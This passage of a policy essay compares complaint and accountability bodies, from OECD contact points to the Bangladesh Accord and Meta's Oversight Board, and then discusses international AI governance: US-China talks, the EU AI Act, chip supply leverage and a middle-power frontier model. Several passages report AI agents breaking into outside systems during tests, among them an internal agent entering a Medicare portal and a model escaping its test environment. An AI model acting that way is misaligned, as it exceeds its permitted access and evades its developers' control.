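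If several contact points could take a case, they first agree which will lead. The lead contact point decides whether the complaint deserves further examination and, if so, offers mediation. It then publishes a final statement, usually with recommendations, and should later check whether the company followed them. Some contact points also state whether the company broke the guidelines, but none can award compensation or make a company take part. A company that ignores the process risks bad publicity and, in a few countries such as Canada, losing government help with foreign trade.

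The OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026) reports 120 new complaints in 2025, more than twice the previous record. The contact points closed 56 cases that year, including 26 they had rejected at the start. The other 30 produced seven agreements and seven findings against companies. Cases that passed the first assessment took 29 months on average, against a target of 12 to 14. Sixteen cases concluded in 2024 included plans for follow-up, but in 2025 the contact points followed up recommendations in only six cases. Companies had fully carried out the recommendations in two of the six and none of them in another two.

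Campaigners' counts, which leave out complaints by individuals and unions, are no more encouraging. OECD Watch's *Examining outcomes of complaints concluded in 2022* found one agreement in 23 cases. The network's reports for the next two years, *Analysing community and NGO-led complaints concluded in 2023* and *Analysing community and NGO-led complaints concluded in 2024*, each counted three agreements. An earlier review of 250 complaints over 15 years, described in SOMO's *OECD watchdog calls for reform of failing complaint system*, concluded that most brought victims no remedy. OECD Watch's latest evaluation, *Annual analysis of community and NGO-led National Contact Point complaints* (2026), says that many complaints have helped but calls for binding law.

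In one case, from April 2021, an international alliance of drivers complained to the Dutch contact point about Uber, partly because its software could automatically block drivers from working. The two sides could not agree on terms for mediation. In May 2025 the contact point found that Uber's practice of removing drivers fell short on transparency, non-discrimination and the handling of complaints. It recommended changes but could not give any driver their job back. Drivers had achieved more in less time by using binding law. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court relied on the EU's data protection law to order Uber to give several British and Portuguese drivers information about automated decisions that affected them.

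### The Bangladesh factory safety accord

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Commercial auditors had already visited factories in the building. Within weeks, two global union federations and dozens of clothing brands signed a five-year contract, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 companies eventually joined. They paid for a team of engineers that inspected about 1,600 factories and published the results.

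A worker who saw a cracked wall or a locked fire exit could complain to the Accord's staff, anonymously if she wished. An engineer then inspected the factory and ordered repairs by a fixed date. If the owner refused, every brand that had signed had to stop buying from him. The brands also had to make sure that their suppliers could afford the repairs. If a brand did not, the unions could take the dispute to a committee with equal numbers of union and brand representatives and a neutral chair. The next step was binding arbitration, in which a private tribunal decides the dispute and ordinary courts enforce its award.

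Owners eventually fixed more than 90% of the hazards that the engineers found on their first visits. The brands stopped buying from more than a hundred factories that would not cooperate. The unions brought arbitration cases against two brands in 2016, and both settled. One agreed to pay $2.3 million, most of it to repair factories. The Accord did not compensate Rana Plaza's victims, who depended on a separate fund that took two years to fill.

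The Accord also needed the host country's consent. In 2018 a Bangladeshi court ordered it to stop its work, and after long negotiations its local operations passed in 2020 to a new council that includes factory owners as well as brands and unions. The brands and unions have since signed new international agreements, including one that covers Pakistan.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta created the Oversight Board to review its decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. A user who has lost an appeal within the company can ask the Board to take the case, and Meta can refer cases too. The Board chooses a few, and a small panel of its members decides whether the post should stay up. Meta must follow the decision unless doing so would break the law. It must also answer the Board's wider recommendations within 60 days, though it may reject them. A committee of the Board tracks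 what Meta does and publishes the results.

In 2022 users sent nearly 1.3 million appeals to Meta's Oversight Board. The Board published 12 full decisions and overturned Meta's original decision in nine. It has since added quicker procedures, but most people who appeal still get no ruling, so it works more like a court that sets precedents than a complaints office. When the Board does take a case, the remedy is real but small. Just Security gives the example of a video in which Taiwanese authorities warned against scams. Meta removed the video, then restored it after the Board's ruling.

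Meta's Oversight Board has 21 members from every continent. Meta chose many of the first members, but the Board now recruits its own. Its authority does not extend to Meta's larger choices. In January 2025, for example, the company ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech without asking the Board first.

### What the better results have in common

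| Regime | Who may complain | Who investigates | What they can order | If the target refuses | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank Inspection Panel | Two or more people whom a project harms or may harm | Three members whom the Bank's board appoints | Nothing; the board approves an action plan | The board can press management or stop the money | 186 complaints by May 2026 |
| Aarhus committee | Any member of the public | Nine unpaid experts whom governments elect | Nothing; they recommend changes | Other governments can caution the country or suspend its treaty rights | 210 complaints by October 2024; over 90 findings by March 2025 |
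| OECD contact points | Anyone with an interest in the case | A government office | Nothing; they mediate and recommend | Bad publicity, and rarely a loss of trade support | In 2025, 56 cases closed, with 7 agreements and 7 findings against companies |
| Bangladesh accord | Factory workers and their representatives | Engineers whom the brands pay | Repairs by a deadline | Brands stop buying; unions take brands to arbitration | About 1,600 factories; over 90% of first hazards fixed; 2 arbitrations settled |
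| Meta's Oversight Board | Users who have lost an appeal to Meta | Members whom the Board recruits | That a post stays up or comes down | Meta breaks its own charter | In 2022, nearly 1.3 million appeals and 12 full decisions, 9 against Meta |

The UN set out its own test of a good complaints body in the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which its Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The American political scientist John Ruggie drafted the principles, which rest on three ideas: states must protect people from abuse by companies, companies must respect human rights wherever they work, and victims need access to a remedy. The principles are not a treaty, but many laws and company policies have copied them. They require a complaints procedure outside the courts to be legitimate, accessible, predictable, fair, transparent, consistent with human rights and able to learn from its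 cases. A company's own procedure should also involve the people it is for.

These criteria describe a fair hearing well, but they don't require anyone to have power over the company. An OECD contact point could meet nearly all of them even if the company refused to take part. The Accord had the best record of the five in getting a physical danger removed. It stood out because a factory owner who ignored an inspector would lose his customers. The World Bank's board controls the money the project needs. By contrast, the Aarhus committee depends on governments to discipline one another, and they have hesitated when the EU or Britain objected.

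A binding contract also seems to help, because it gives the complainant's side something to enforce, though the case for contracts is weaker than the Accord's admirers suggest. North American brands that disliked the Accord's terms formed a rival programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, under which unions could not take a brand to arbitration. The Alliance reported that its factories had also completed more than 90% of their repairs by 2018. If that figure is right, the buyers' threat to leave may have mattered more than the unions' right to arbitration. The contract may still have mattered in another way, since brands had reason to fear that customers would compare the two programmes.

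The value of independence is visible mainly when someone threatens it. At the 2025 Aarhus meeting, the European Commission nominated one of its own lawyers to the committee that judges the EU. Norway, Switzerland and the committee's chair objected, and the Commission accepted another candidate. Independent members can do little without a budget, so a complaints body also needs money that its targets cannot withhold. Publishing follow-up takes fewer resources than either. It cannot force a company to act, but without it nobody outside the company knows whether it did.

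Complainants also need help. In the OECD cases closed in 2025, contact points accepted 86% of complaints involving campaign groups but only 39% of those from individuals. Some of the individuals' complaints were probably outside the contact points' remit, but people without lawyers also struggle to present a strong case. Complainants may also need protection from retaliation, on which the Panel issued guidelines in 2016. By mid-2026, the Aarhus Convention's special rapporteur was dealing with more than 100 complaints of threats and harassment against environmental campaigners.

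Five chosen cases cannot prove that any of these conditions causes success. All five bodies survived long enough to become well known, and a list of failed ones might show the same features. The conditions also tend to occur together. The Accord had a contract, powerful buyers, public reports and worldwide press coverage of more than 1,100 recent deaths, so we cannot tell how it would have done with only three of these. The cases also differ in difficulty, since an engineer can repair a fire door more easily than a ministry can reform the cost of going to court.

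Experiments can isolate a single condition. In one, the economist Laura Boudreau worked with the Alliance to randomly choose which of 84 Bangladeshi factories would have a law on safety committees enforced by the brands. Enforcement made factories more likely to obey the law and improved safety slightly. This is good evidence that pressure from buyers works, at least in an industry where a few foreign buyers can determine whether a factory survives.

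### A patient in Kenya

AI companies sell to far more customers and depend less on any one of them. Achieng, an imaginary teacher in Kisumu, in western Kenya, shows a dark patch on the sole of her foot to a clinic in a local chain that uses an app built on an American company's frontier model. The app classes the patch as harmless. A year later, a hospital doctor finds that it is melanoma, a skin cancer, and has spread. Such misdiagnoses are already a known problem for patients whose skin tones are missing from the training data.

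Her most promising option is to pursue the clinic. She can complain to Kenya's medical regulator, which licenses clinics, and sue for negligence. A Kenyan court has clear power over a Kenyan business and can award damages. But the clinic may be too small to pay, and it will probably say that it trusted the model. If the developer's terms forbid using the model for diagnosis without a doctor's review, the developer will blame the clinic.

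Kenya's Data Protection Commissioner is another possibility. A 2019 law gives people the right not to have a machine alone make important decisions about them, and it covers foreign companies that process the data of people in Kenya. The commissioner should finish an investigation within 90 days and can order compensation. This is quicker than anything in the table, but the law mainly concerns how companies handle data. If a nurse glanced at the app's answer before sending Achieng home, the clinic can argue that a person made the decision.

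She could also sue the developer in Kenya. In April 2025 the High Court there ruled that it could hear a claim that Facebook's algorithms had spread violent content during the war in neighbouring Ethiopia. A month later it ordered the company behind Worldcoin, a project Sam Altman co-founded, to delete biometric data it had collected from Kenyans. Her case would therefore not necessarily fail for lack of jurisdiction. But the Facebook plaintiffs had filed in December 2022, and it took them more than two years just to establish that the court could hear their claim.

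Getting evidence would be harder. American law lets a federal court order someone in its district to produce evidence for a foreign lawsuit, so Achieng could ask a judge in San Francisco for the developer's records. She would need an American lawyer, and the judge could refuse. The records may be gone by then, because developers commonly delete business customers' data after about a month, and her cancer was found after a year. The developer may also have replaced the model.

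Suppose she gets past all this and shows that the app misses 15 of every 100 such cancers in dark skin, including the 10 that doctors would also miss. Among 1,000 patients with the disease, the app would miss 150, and doctors would have caught 50 of those. Each of the 150 has only a one-in-three chance of being one of the 50 whom doctors would have caught. A civil court normally asks whether the defendant more probably than not caused the harm, so every patient could lose her case even though the app had harmed 50 of them.

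Achieng's remaining option is to complain under the OECD guidelines. Kenya does not follow them and has no contact point, but the developer operates from the United States, whose contact point could take the complaint. In about a quarter of the cases closed in 2025, the company was likewise based in a country that follows the guidelines and the harm occurred in one that does not. Achieng could also cite the OECD's 2026 guidance on how companies should look for and prevent harm from AI. If she complained alone, the contact point would probably reject her complaint, judging by the figures for individuals. If it accepted the complaint, it would offer mediation, which the developer could decline. She might then wait 29 months for a statement, and she might not live that long. The statement would probably not take a side, because the American contact point does not traditionally rule on whether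 a company broke the guidelines.

The Guiding Principles would not settle the matter either. They expect a company that has caused or contributed to harm to provide a remedy or help with one. When a business partner causes the harm and the company is linked to it only through its product, the company should use its influence on the partner but need not compensate anyone. A developer will say it is only linked. Achieng can answer that it contributed by selling the model to a clinic without testing it on dark skin, but no institution has the power to decide between them.

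If IFC had invested in the clinics, she could also complain to CAO. She would then have a case against a lender with real influence over the clinics, but only because IFC happened to finance them.

### What a complaints body for AI would need

In a better system, Kenya's public health insurer and the foreign donors that help pay for care could use the same kind of influence deliberately. They could refuse to fund AI tools unless the clinic and the developer had both signed a binding agreement. In Grant and Keohane's terms, this would turn market and fiscal pressure into something closer to legal accountability.

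Under such an agreement, Achieng or a patients' group could complain for free in English, Swahili or Dholuo. The companies would have to keep records of medical use for, say, five years, along with a working copy of each version of the model. Investigators whom neither company could dismiss would test the version she had used on her photograph and several thousand others from patients with similar skin. They would publish the error rates but not the model.

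If the app missed cancers as often as in the example, the body could pay each of the 150 patients a third of her losses without making her prove that she was one of the 50. The developer would still pay about what it owed in total. Either side could take a disputed decision to arbitration. Kenya and the United States both belong to the New York Convention, a treaty under which national courts enforce arbitration awards from other member countries, so an American court would normally make the developer pay. The insurer would stop funding the app until the developer or the clinic had fixed it, and investigators would test it again after six months and publish the result.

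Signatories would pay for the body through a compulsory fee, like the industry fund in the *Just Security* proposal for independent oversight. An appointments committee could choose the investigators for a single fixed term to keep them independent. The committee would have a neutral chair and equal numbers of members from patients' groups and companies.

The plan depends on whether the developer wants the business. Kenya alone is a small customer, and a company might leave the market rather than open its records. Several African governments buying together would be harder to refuse, especially if large donors applied the same condition everywhere. No contract with developers can fully cover open models, because a clinic can download one without its maker's knowledge. In that case the clinic or its insurer would have to bear the whole liability, which would at least encourage clinics to choose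 models whose makers had signed the contract.

### Where the comparison fails

Achieng's case is fairly easy because she knows which app she used and her doctor can say what it got wrong. Many people will never find out that AI affected what happened to them. An asylum seeker may learn only that an official did not believe him. Bias in a model is also harder to see than the crack a Bangladeshi worker could see in her factory's wall, because it often appears only when someone compares thousands of decisions. A complaints body for AI would therefore need the power to start its own investigations, rather than wait for complaints as the Inspection Panel does. Companies would also need a duty to tell people when AI had affected an important decision.

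Older regimes are also far too slow for AI. A developer that releases a new version every three months would go through nine or ten during an average OECD case, and more than thirty during the eight years or so that the Aarhus committee spent on Britain's EU bill. People might learn little about the version in use from findings about the first one.

People killed in a catastrophe cannot file complaints, and money would mean little to the survivors of an engineered pandemic. But some older regimes can act before harm occurs. The Inspection Panel accepts complaints about harm that is likely but has not yet happened, and the Aarhus Convention requires governments to consult the public while all options are still open. People could similarly have a right to challenge a developer's safety case before it releases a model, or before it lets its agents act freely on the internet, as OpenAI did.

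They would have to know what the developer was planning to use that right. The World Bank publishes its policies and most of its project documents, and anyone can visit the site of a dam. But a frontier developer keeps its unreleased models secret from competitors, and sometimes has to hide safety test results from criminals who could use them. The OpenAI agent that entered the Medicare portal was an internal system the public had never heard of.

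Some courts that hear secret evidence use special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who see the evidence and argue for a person who isn't allowed to see it. Britain and Canada use them in immigration cases that involve national security. A special advocate could examine a dangerous AI model on behalf of people abroad and challenge the company's account of it. But those people would have to trust the advocate, because she could not tell them what was in the secret evidence.

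## Can limits work if the United States, China or the leading companies refuse?

A special advocate could examine a secret model only if a government insisted on it. The United States and China are best placed to insist, but neither has accepted outside limits on frontier AI. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that the United States controlled about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15%. If every other country stopped building frontier models, about 90% of that capacity would be unaffected.

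### The American position

At the UN on 22 September 2026, Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI. He said he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution", according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), and that the Department of Justice would do any monitoring AI needed. The day before, he had posted "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", as Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech* reports. He also dismissed the dangers, saying that the people who warn about AI are the ones who exaggerated global warming.

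That last reason is the weakest, because the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic are among those giving the warnings. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, reports that they were on their way to the UN to ask for the oversight Trump had just rejected. The race with China is a better reason. The United States has the most frontier AI, so it would give up more than any other country under a worldwide limit, and it would lose its lead if China cheated. This is a reason for the United States not to slow down alone, but it doesn't rule out an agreement with China that both sides could check.

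Trump seems to object mainly to AI rules that other countries would help to write. On 19 November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). On the same day, Fox News published an interview in which he said that he and Xi Jinping, China's president, both favoured safety rules and planned to work on "reasonable" ones together, according to the Dutch site Nieuws.nl's *Trump zegt dat Xi en hij streven naar gematigde AI-regels*. A deal between the two leaders might make everyone safer, but people in other countries, such as Australia and Kenya, would have no part in making it.

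### The Chinese position

China's government takes nearly the opposite position in public. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said on 28 September that China wants the UN to be the "main channel" for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In July, Xi said that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country". At the Shanghai conference where he spoke, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South, Asia Times (2026) reports.

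Yet neither China nor the United States signed the Finnish and Norwegian call in September, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*. Supporting the UN places little constraint on China as long as the UN's AI bodies cannot inspect anything. China's support would be more credible if its officials said they would admit foreign inspectors to Chinese data centres.

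Chinese developers face more control at home before release than American ones do. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules require respect for "core socialist values", and officials test how models answer political questions. The rules don't cover models that developers don't release to the public, so they probably wouldn't apply to an internal agent like the one that entered the Medicare portal.

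China's government has strong control over companies and can hold back a release, a power that Anthropic wants Congress to create in the United States. But Chinese officials face almost no public accountability for how they use this power, because no independent newspaper, union or opposition party can make them explain their decisions.

### The dialogue between the two governments

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to hold talks on AI, and the first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After their summit in Washington later that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses Trump's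 preferred term, "super intelligence".

Neither statement gives much detail on how the channel would work. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House gave no starting date, and nobody has said which incidents would justify a warning or what each side would share. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, points out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then agree with the other on a threshold. If the agent in the Medicare case had entered a Chinese ministry's portal, for example, a hotline between the governments would have been no use until OpenAI noticed the intrusion and told American officials.

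Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the US side in the talks, set out wider aims on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Ten days later he said Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* quotes him as adding that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", which leaves open what counts as major.

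If this understanding holds, it goes further than the one in November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House put the 2024 understanding in writing, but no written statement from Shenzhen included the new one, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese embassy said only that AI must always remain under human control, which is vaguer.

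United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) reports that the United States and China set their next round of AI talks for 27 November. Neither government appears to have published any results by early December. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, leaving AI to the trade negotiators has an advantage, because they meet often and their channel is fairly stable, but the talks are likely to lean towards export controls. This arrangement could help safety, but either side could also trade safety measures for concessions on tariffs or chips. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its scrutiny of chip exports to several countries and restricted Chinese companies' remote use of AI chips. A government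 will be slow to admit that its models have escaped control if the officials across the table also decide which chips it can buy.

### Access to the European market

Countries that can't make the United States or China sign a treaty can still set conditions for companies that want to sell there. The EU's AI Act is the most advanced attempt. Developers of general-purpose AI models must document them, and those whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

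The EU's power to close its market probably matters more than its fines. For a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue, a fifth of it from the EU, the largest possible fine would be $1.2 billion, while losing the market would cost $8 billion in revenue a year. The developer will comply if compliance costs less than that, and people outside the EU benefit if it then applies the same rule everywhere.

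Whether a European rule protects people elsewhere depends on what it covers. A developer normally trains one model for the whole world, so Australians also benefit when a European test uncovers a dangerous flaw. But the developer can easily release that model at different times in different places. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its upcoming models for text and images from the EU because the rules there were unpredictable. A European rule that only delays release may therefore make Europeans wait while people elsewhere use the model. The EU's AI Act also has little power over a company that trains a model but never offers it in Europe.

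The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, has so far mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, reports more than 30 recipients, some asked about safety and others about copyright. By mid-October the Office had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into other organizations' systems during tests.

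Those incidents exposed a possible gap in the law. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, and some lawyers think it doesn't cover the break-ins. A Commission official replied that the Act does apply once a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, this broad reading could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies. The dispute matters beyond Europe because a law that ignores internal models would not cover the kind of system that entered the Medicare portal.

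The companies have partly cooperated. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said they had answered the first requests and reported incidents, but that she still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some incidents from the press. On 6 November her officials asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that formal investigations were possible, so press reports that one had already begun were premature. In mid-October, Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported that the Commission had not found a breach or imposed a penalty, and it doesn't appear to have done either since.

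OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which describes one way to comply with the AI Act. Meta refused in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety. The Act still applies to companies that refuse the code, and this is the main advantage of a law over an agreement like the White House Accord. The law also gives people ways to challenge companies. The AI Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Since 2 December, people have been able to complain or go to court over AI systems that make sexual images of someone without consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

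Pressure to weaken the EU's AI Act comes from both European companies and the American government. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The next month Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. The EU has since postponed its rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, until at least December 2027. It did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models, but officials who might fine OpenAI know that the American government could respond with tariffs on cars.

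The United States could also withhold the models themselves. On 2 June 2026 Anthropic gave European bodies, including the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos 5, a model that can find flaws in critical software. Ten days later the US Department of Commerce ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals. The department lifted the order on 1 July, and its stated reason had proved overstated, according to Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey's *Access is Not Safety*. Market access gives a buyer leverage only while the seller needs the buyer more than the buyer needs the product, which may not be true for cyberdefence.

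### Chip-making equipment

The Dutch and Taiwanese governments have leverage over the supply of AI chips. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only commercial supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses them to make most of the world's leading AI chips, including Nvidia's. In principle, the two governments could require buyers to register large data centres and admit inspectors.

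Governments have already restricted China's supply of chipmaking equipment, though to preserve a lead and not to make AI safer. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has never let ASML ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China. This left Chinese manufacturers with older equipment, so they could make advanced chips only slowly and expensively. They have also worked harder to replace what they can't buy. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, though it had not yet produced a working chip. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributed weak Chinese demand for one of Nvidia's chips to China's development of its own. Supply restrictions may therefore lose their effect within a few years, and each one gives the target another reason to become independent.

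Using the supply of chips and chipmaking machines as leverage against the United States would be much harder. ASML's machines depend on American parts, including a light source made in California, so the US government could stop production in return. Taiwan relies on American weapons. A cut-off would also take effect slowly, because data centres could keep using the chips they already have. Withdrawing maintenance from chip factories would work faster than stopping sales of new machines, but would disrupt the supply of chips for phones and cars everywhere. A threat this damaging to the governments making it is hard to believe, except perhaps after a disaster.

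### Public purchasing

Governments can also influence companies as customers, which requires no new powers. In 1993 President Bill Clinton ordered US federal agencies to buy computers that met Energy Star, a new energy-efficiency standard. The government was the world's largest buyer of computers, and manufacturers soon sold efficient machines to everyone because making a separate government version made little sense. Health services could have a similar effect on frontier models if they insisted on outside testing.

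The precedent makes pressure from public buyers look a little more promising than it is for AI. Saving electricity cost the manufacturers very little, but delaying a model or revealing its flaws could cost a developer a lot. The buyer was also the American government, and no other government has comparable influence over American companies. Public buyers outside the United States would have to act together, and each would be tempted to drop the shared demands in exchange for a discount or earlier access.

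A government also gets its best terms before it signs, so the contract should cover testing, incident reports and transfer to another supplier. A business can change suppliers when it dislikes the terms, but Abecassis and colleagues note that people cannot opt out of public services such as tax or health. Once an agency has built those services around a foreign model, it can hardly threaten to leave, as the American military found when it tried to remove Claude.

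### A frontier model built by middle powers

All these levers would be stronger if the countries using them had their own frontier model. A memo by Abecassis and colleagues, hosted by Oxford's AI governance initiative, proposes that middle powers build one together. Training a model costs about the same however many people later use it, so ten countries can share a cost that none would bear alone.

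| Year | Largest training run | Largest computing cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

If ten countries split the cost of the 2028 cluster, each would pay about $2 billion, which a large European state could afford. However, the figures cover only one training run or one cluster, leave out salaries, and may be much too low. The memo mentions that Amodei had expected training runs of $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, about four to nine times its own projection, and it repeats a warning from the data's source that the method has significant limitations. If training costs kept growing 2.4 times a year, as the memo assumes up to 2028, a run in 2030 would cost about $38 billion.

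Computing power is scarcer than money. In October 2025 the other six members of the G7 group of rich democracies had known clusters equivalent to 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while the United States had 1,079,000, nearly 14 times as many. The EU plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027, which would narrow the gap if American companies stopped adding chips. But the memo values the EU's commitments at just over €20 billion, while American companies were expected to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone. The memo argues that a partnership could use less computing power more efficiently, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek did, and could concentrate on reliability instead of matching every rival product.

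The memo counts 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China. That number makes its case on talent look stronger than it is. It includes people who emigrated years ago and may not want to return, and widely cited researchers may not know how to run a huge training project.

The most serious objection, which appears in the memo's notes, is that the partners would in practice need chips designed by American companies, so the United States, whose control they wanted to escape, could still cut them off. Hatz, who co-wrote the memo, and Andersson Lipcsey add that Europe has about a tenth of America's operational computing power and will probably remain far behind until 2030. Data centres in several countries can now share one training run, but nobody has shown that the newest methods for sharing a run are effective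 at the scale of the largest models. Joint projects between governments can also be slow. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that the memo lists among its precedents, was meant to start operating in 2016 and is now due to begin research in 2034.

Adopting open models would be cheaper, though the memo places them between three and more than six months behind the best closed ones. It also raises the concerns that licences limit some uses and that governments will stop developers from releasing the most dangerous models openly. These concerns seem right for defence, but a model six months behind the best would be good enough for most hospitals and tax offices.

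A successful partnership would help with limits because its members could refuse an unsafe American model and still have access to frontier AI. It would also add another developer to the race. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey admit that shared ownership alone would not make the project careful, and governments that had spent billions on catching up might resist calls to slow down. The most likely gain over the next few years is more modest. Even if the project never reached the frontier, it would train engineers who could evaluate other developers' models, and most governments have very few people who can do this.

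### Whether partial rules move development elsewhere

Critics of partial coalitions argue that the rules mostly hurt the countries that make them. Developers can train models wherever they find chips and power, and serve customers from abroad. If the coalition's rules make development more expensive, companies and staff will move to countries with looser rules, and the coalition will lose both the industry and its influence over it.

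International finance provides a good precedent. In 1963 the US government proposed a tax on foreign securities bought by Americans, to keep dollars at home. Foreign companies and governments that had been borrowing in New York began to issue dollar bonds in London instead. The tax ended in 1974, but the business did not return. If the strongest economy in the world could not keep a mobile industry under its own rules, a few middle powers have reason to worry that they could not do so with AI. A trained model moves as easily as money, although a large data centre is harder to move.

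The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, is the best example of limits working even though large countries refused them at first. About two dozen countries and the European Community signed it in 1987 and agreed to cut their use of ozone-depleting chemicals. China and India, which expected to need far more of these chemicals, stayed out. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members, so companies gained less by moving factories to those countries. In 1990 the members also created a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and by 2009 every UN member had ratified the treaty.

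An AI coalition could copy the Montreal Protocol's combination of trade restrictions and aid. It could refuse models and services from developers that reject its tests, and offer computing power and shared models to countries that accept them. China's partners in the Global South want access to technology above all, so the offer might influence them more than the threat. The comparison has a large flaw, though, because in 1987 the United States was the biggest producer of ozone-depleting chemicals and wanted the treaty, and its companies were developing substitutes to sell. In 2026 the American government opposed global rules on AI, and there was no substitute for the technology.

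Rules that only some countries adopt will probably work best where a company would gain little by leaving those countries' markets. Outside testing and incident reporting cost a developer far less than losing its European customers, and would protect people elsewhere too. A training limit adopted only by the middle powers would achieve almost nothing, since they do so little of the training.

### The danger of a regime that is too strong

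A regime that could bind the United States and China might itself have too much power. It would need to inspect data centres, track who owns the world's chips, and impose penalties that even a superpower would fear. Whoever controlled it could exempt their own projects, shut down rivals and monitor much of the world's computing. People who disagree with Trump about everything else might share the fear behind his remark about globalist schemes.

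Governments faced this problem with nuclear weapons in 1946, when the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear activity. It would also punish violators, and no country could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls worked. The Soviet Union refused, partly because it expected America and its allies to dominate the authority. China's government could object to an AI agency that Western states designed for much the same reason, as Trump could to one run by the UN.

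Individuals also need protection from international bodies. In October 2001, five weeks after the attacks of 11 September, the UN Security Council's sanctions committee listed a Saudi businessman, Yassin Kadi, as a supporter of terrorism. Governments froze his assets, and he had no hearing to answer the evidence. In 2008 the EU's highest court struck down the European order against him. The Security Council created an ombudsperson in 2009 to review requests for removal from the list, and its committee removed Kadi in 2012. A global AI body would most likely gain its powers just as quickly after a catastrophe, when few people would want to discuss safeguards.

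Supporters of strong international limits propose several safeguards. The red lines campaign would confine the regime to a few extreme dangers and leave punishment to national regulators, and One Project's division of labour would prevent any one body from both writing and enforcing a rule. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record fingerprints of a model during training. Inspectors could then check a developer's declaration against the fingerprints without seeing the model or its data. Abecassis and colleagues rely on the mix of members in their joint project, because states with different interests would struggle to agree to withhold the technology from everyone else.

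Older treaties suggest further protections. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a surprise inspection of another, but three-quarters of the governing council can stop one they consider abusive. The inspected state may also cover equipment unrelated to the complaint. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required its members to decide after 25 years whether to extend it. An expiry date is a limited safeguard, however, because in 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, along with the privileges of the five nuclear powers.

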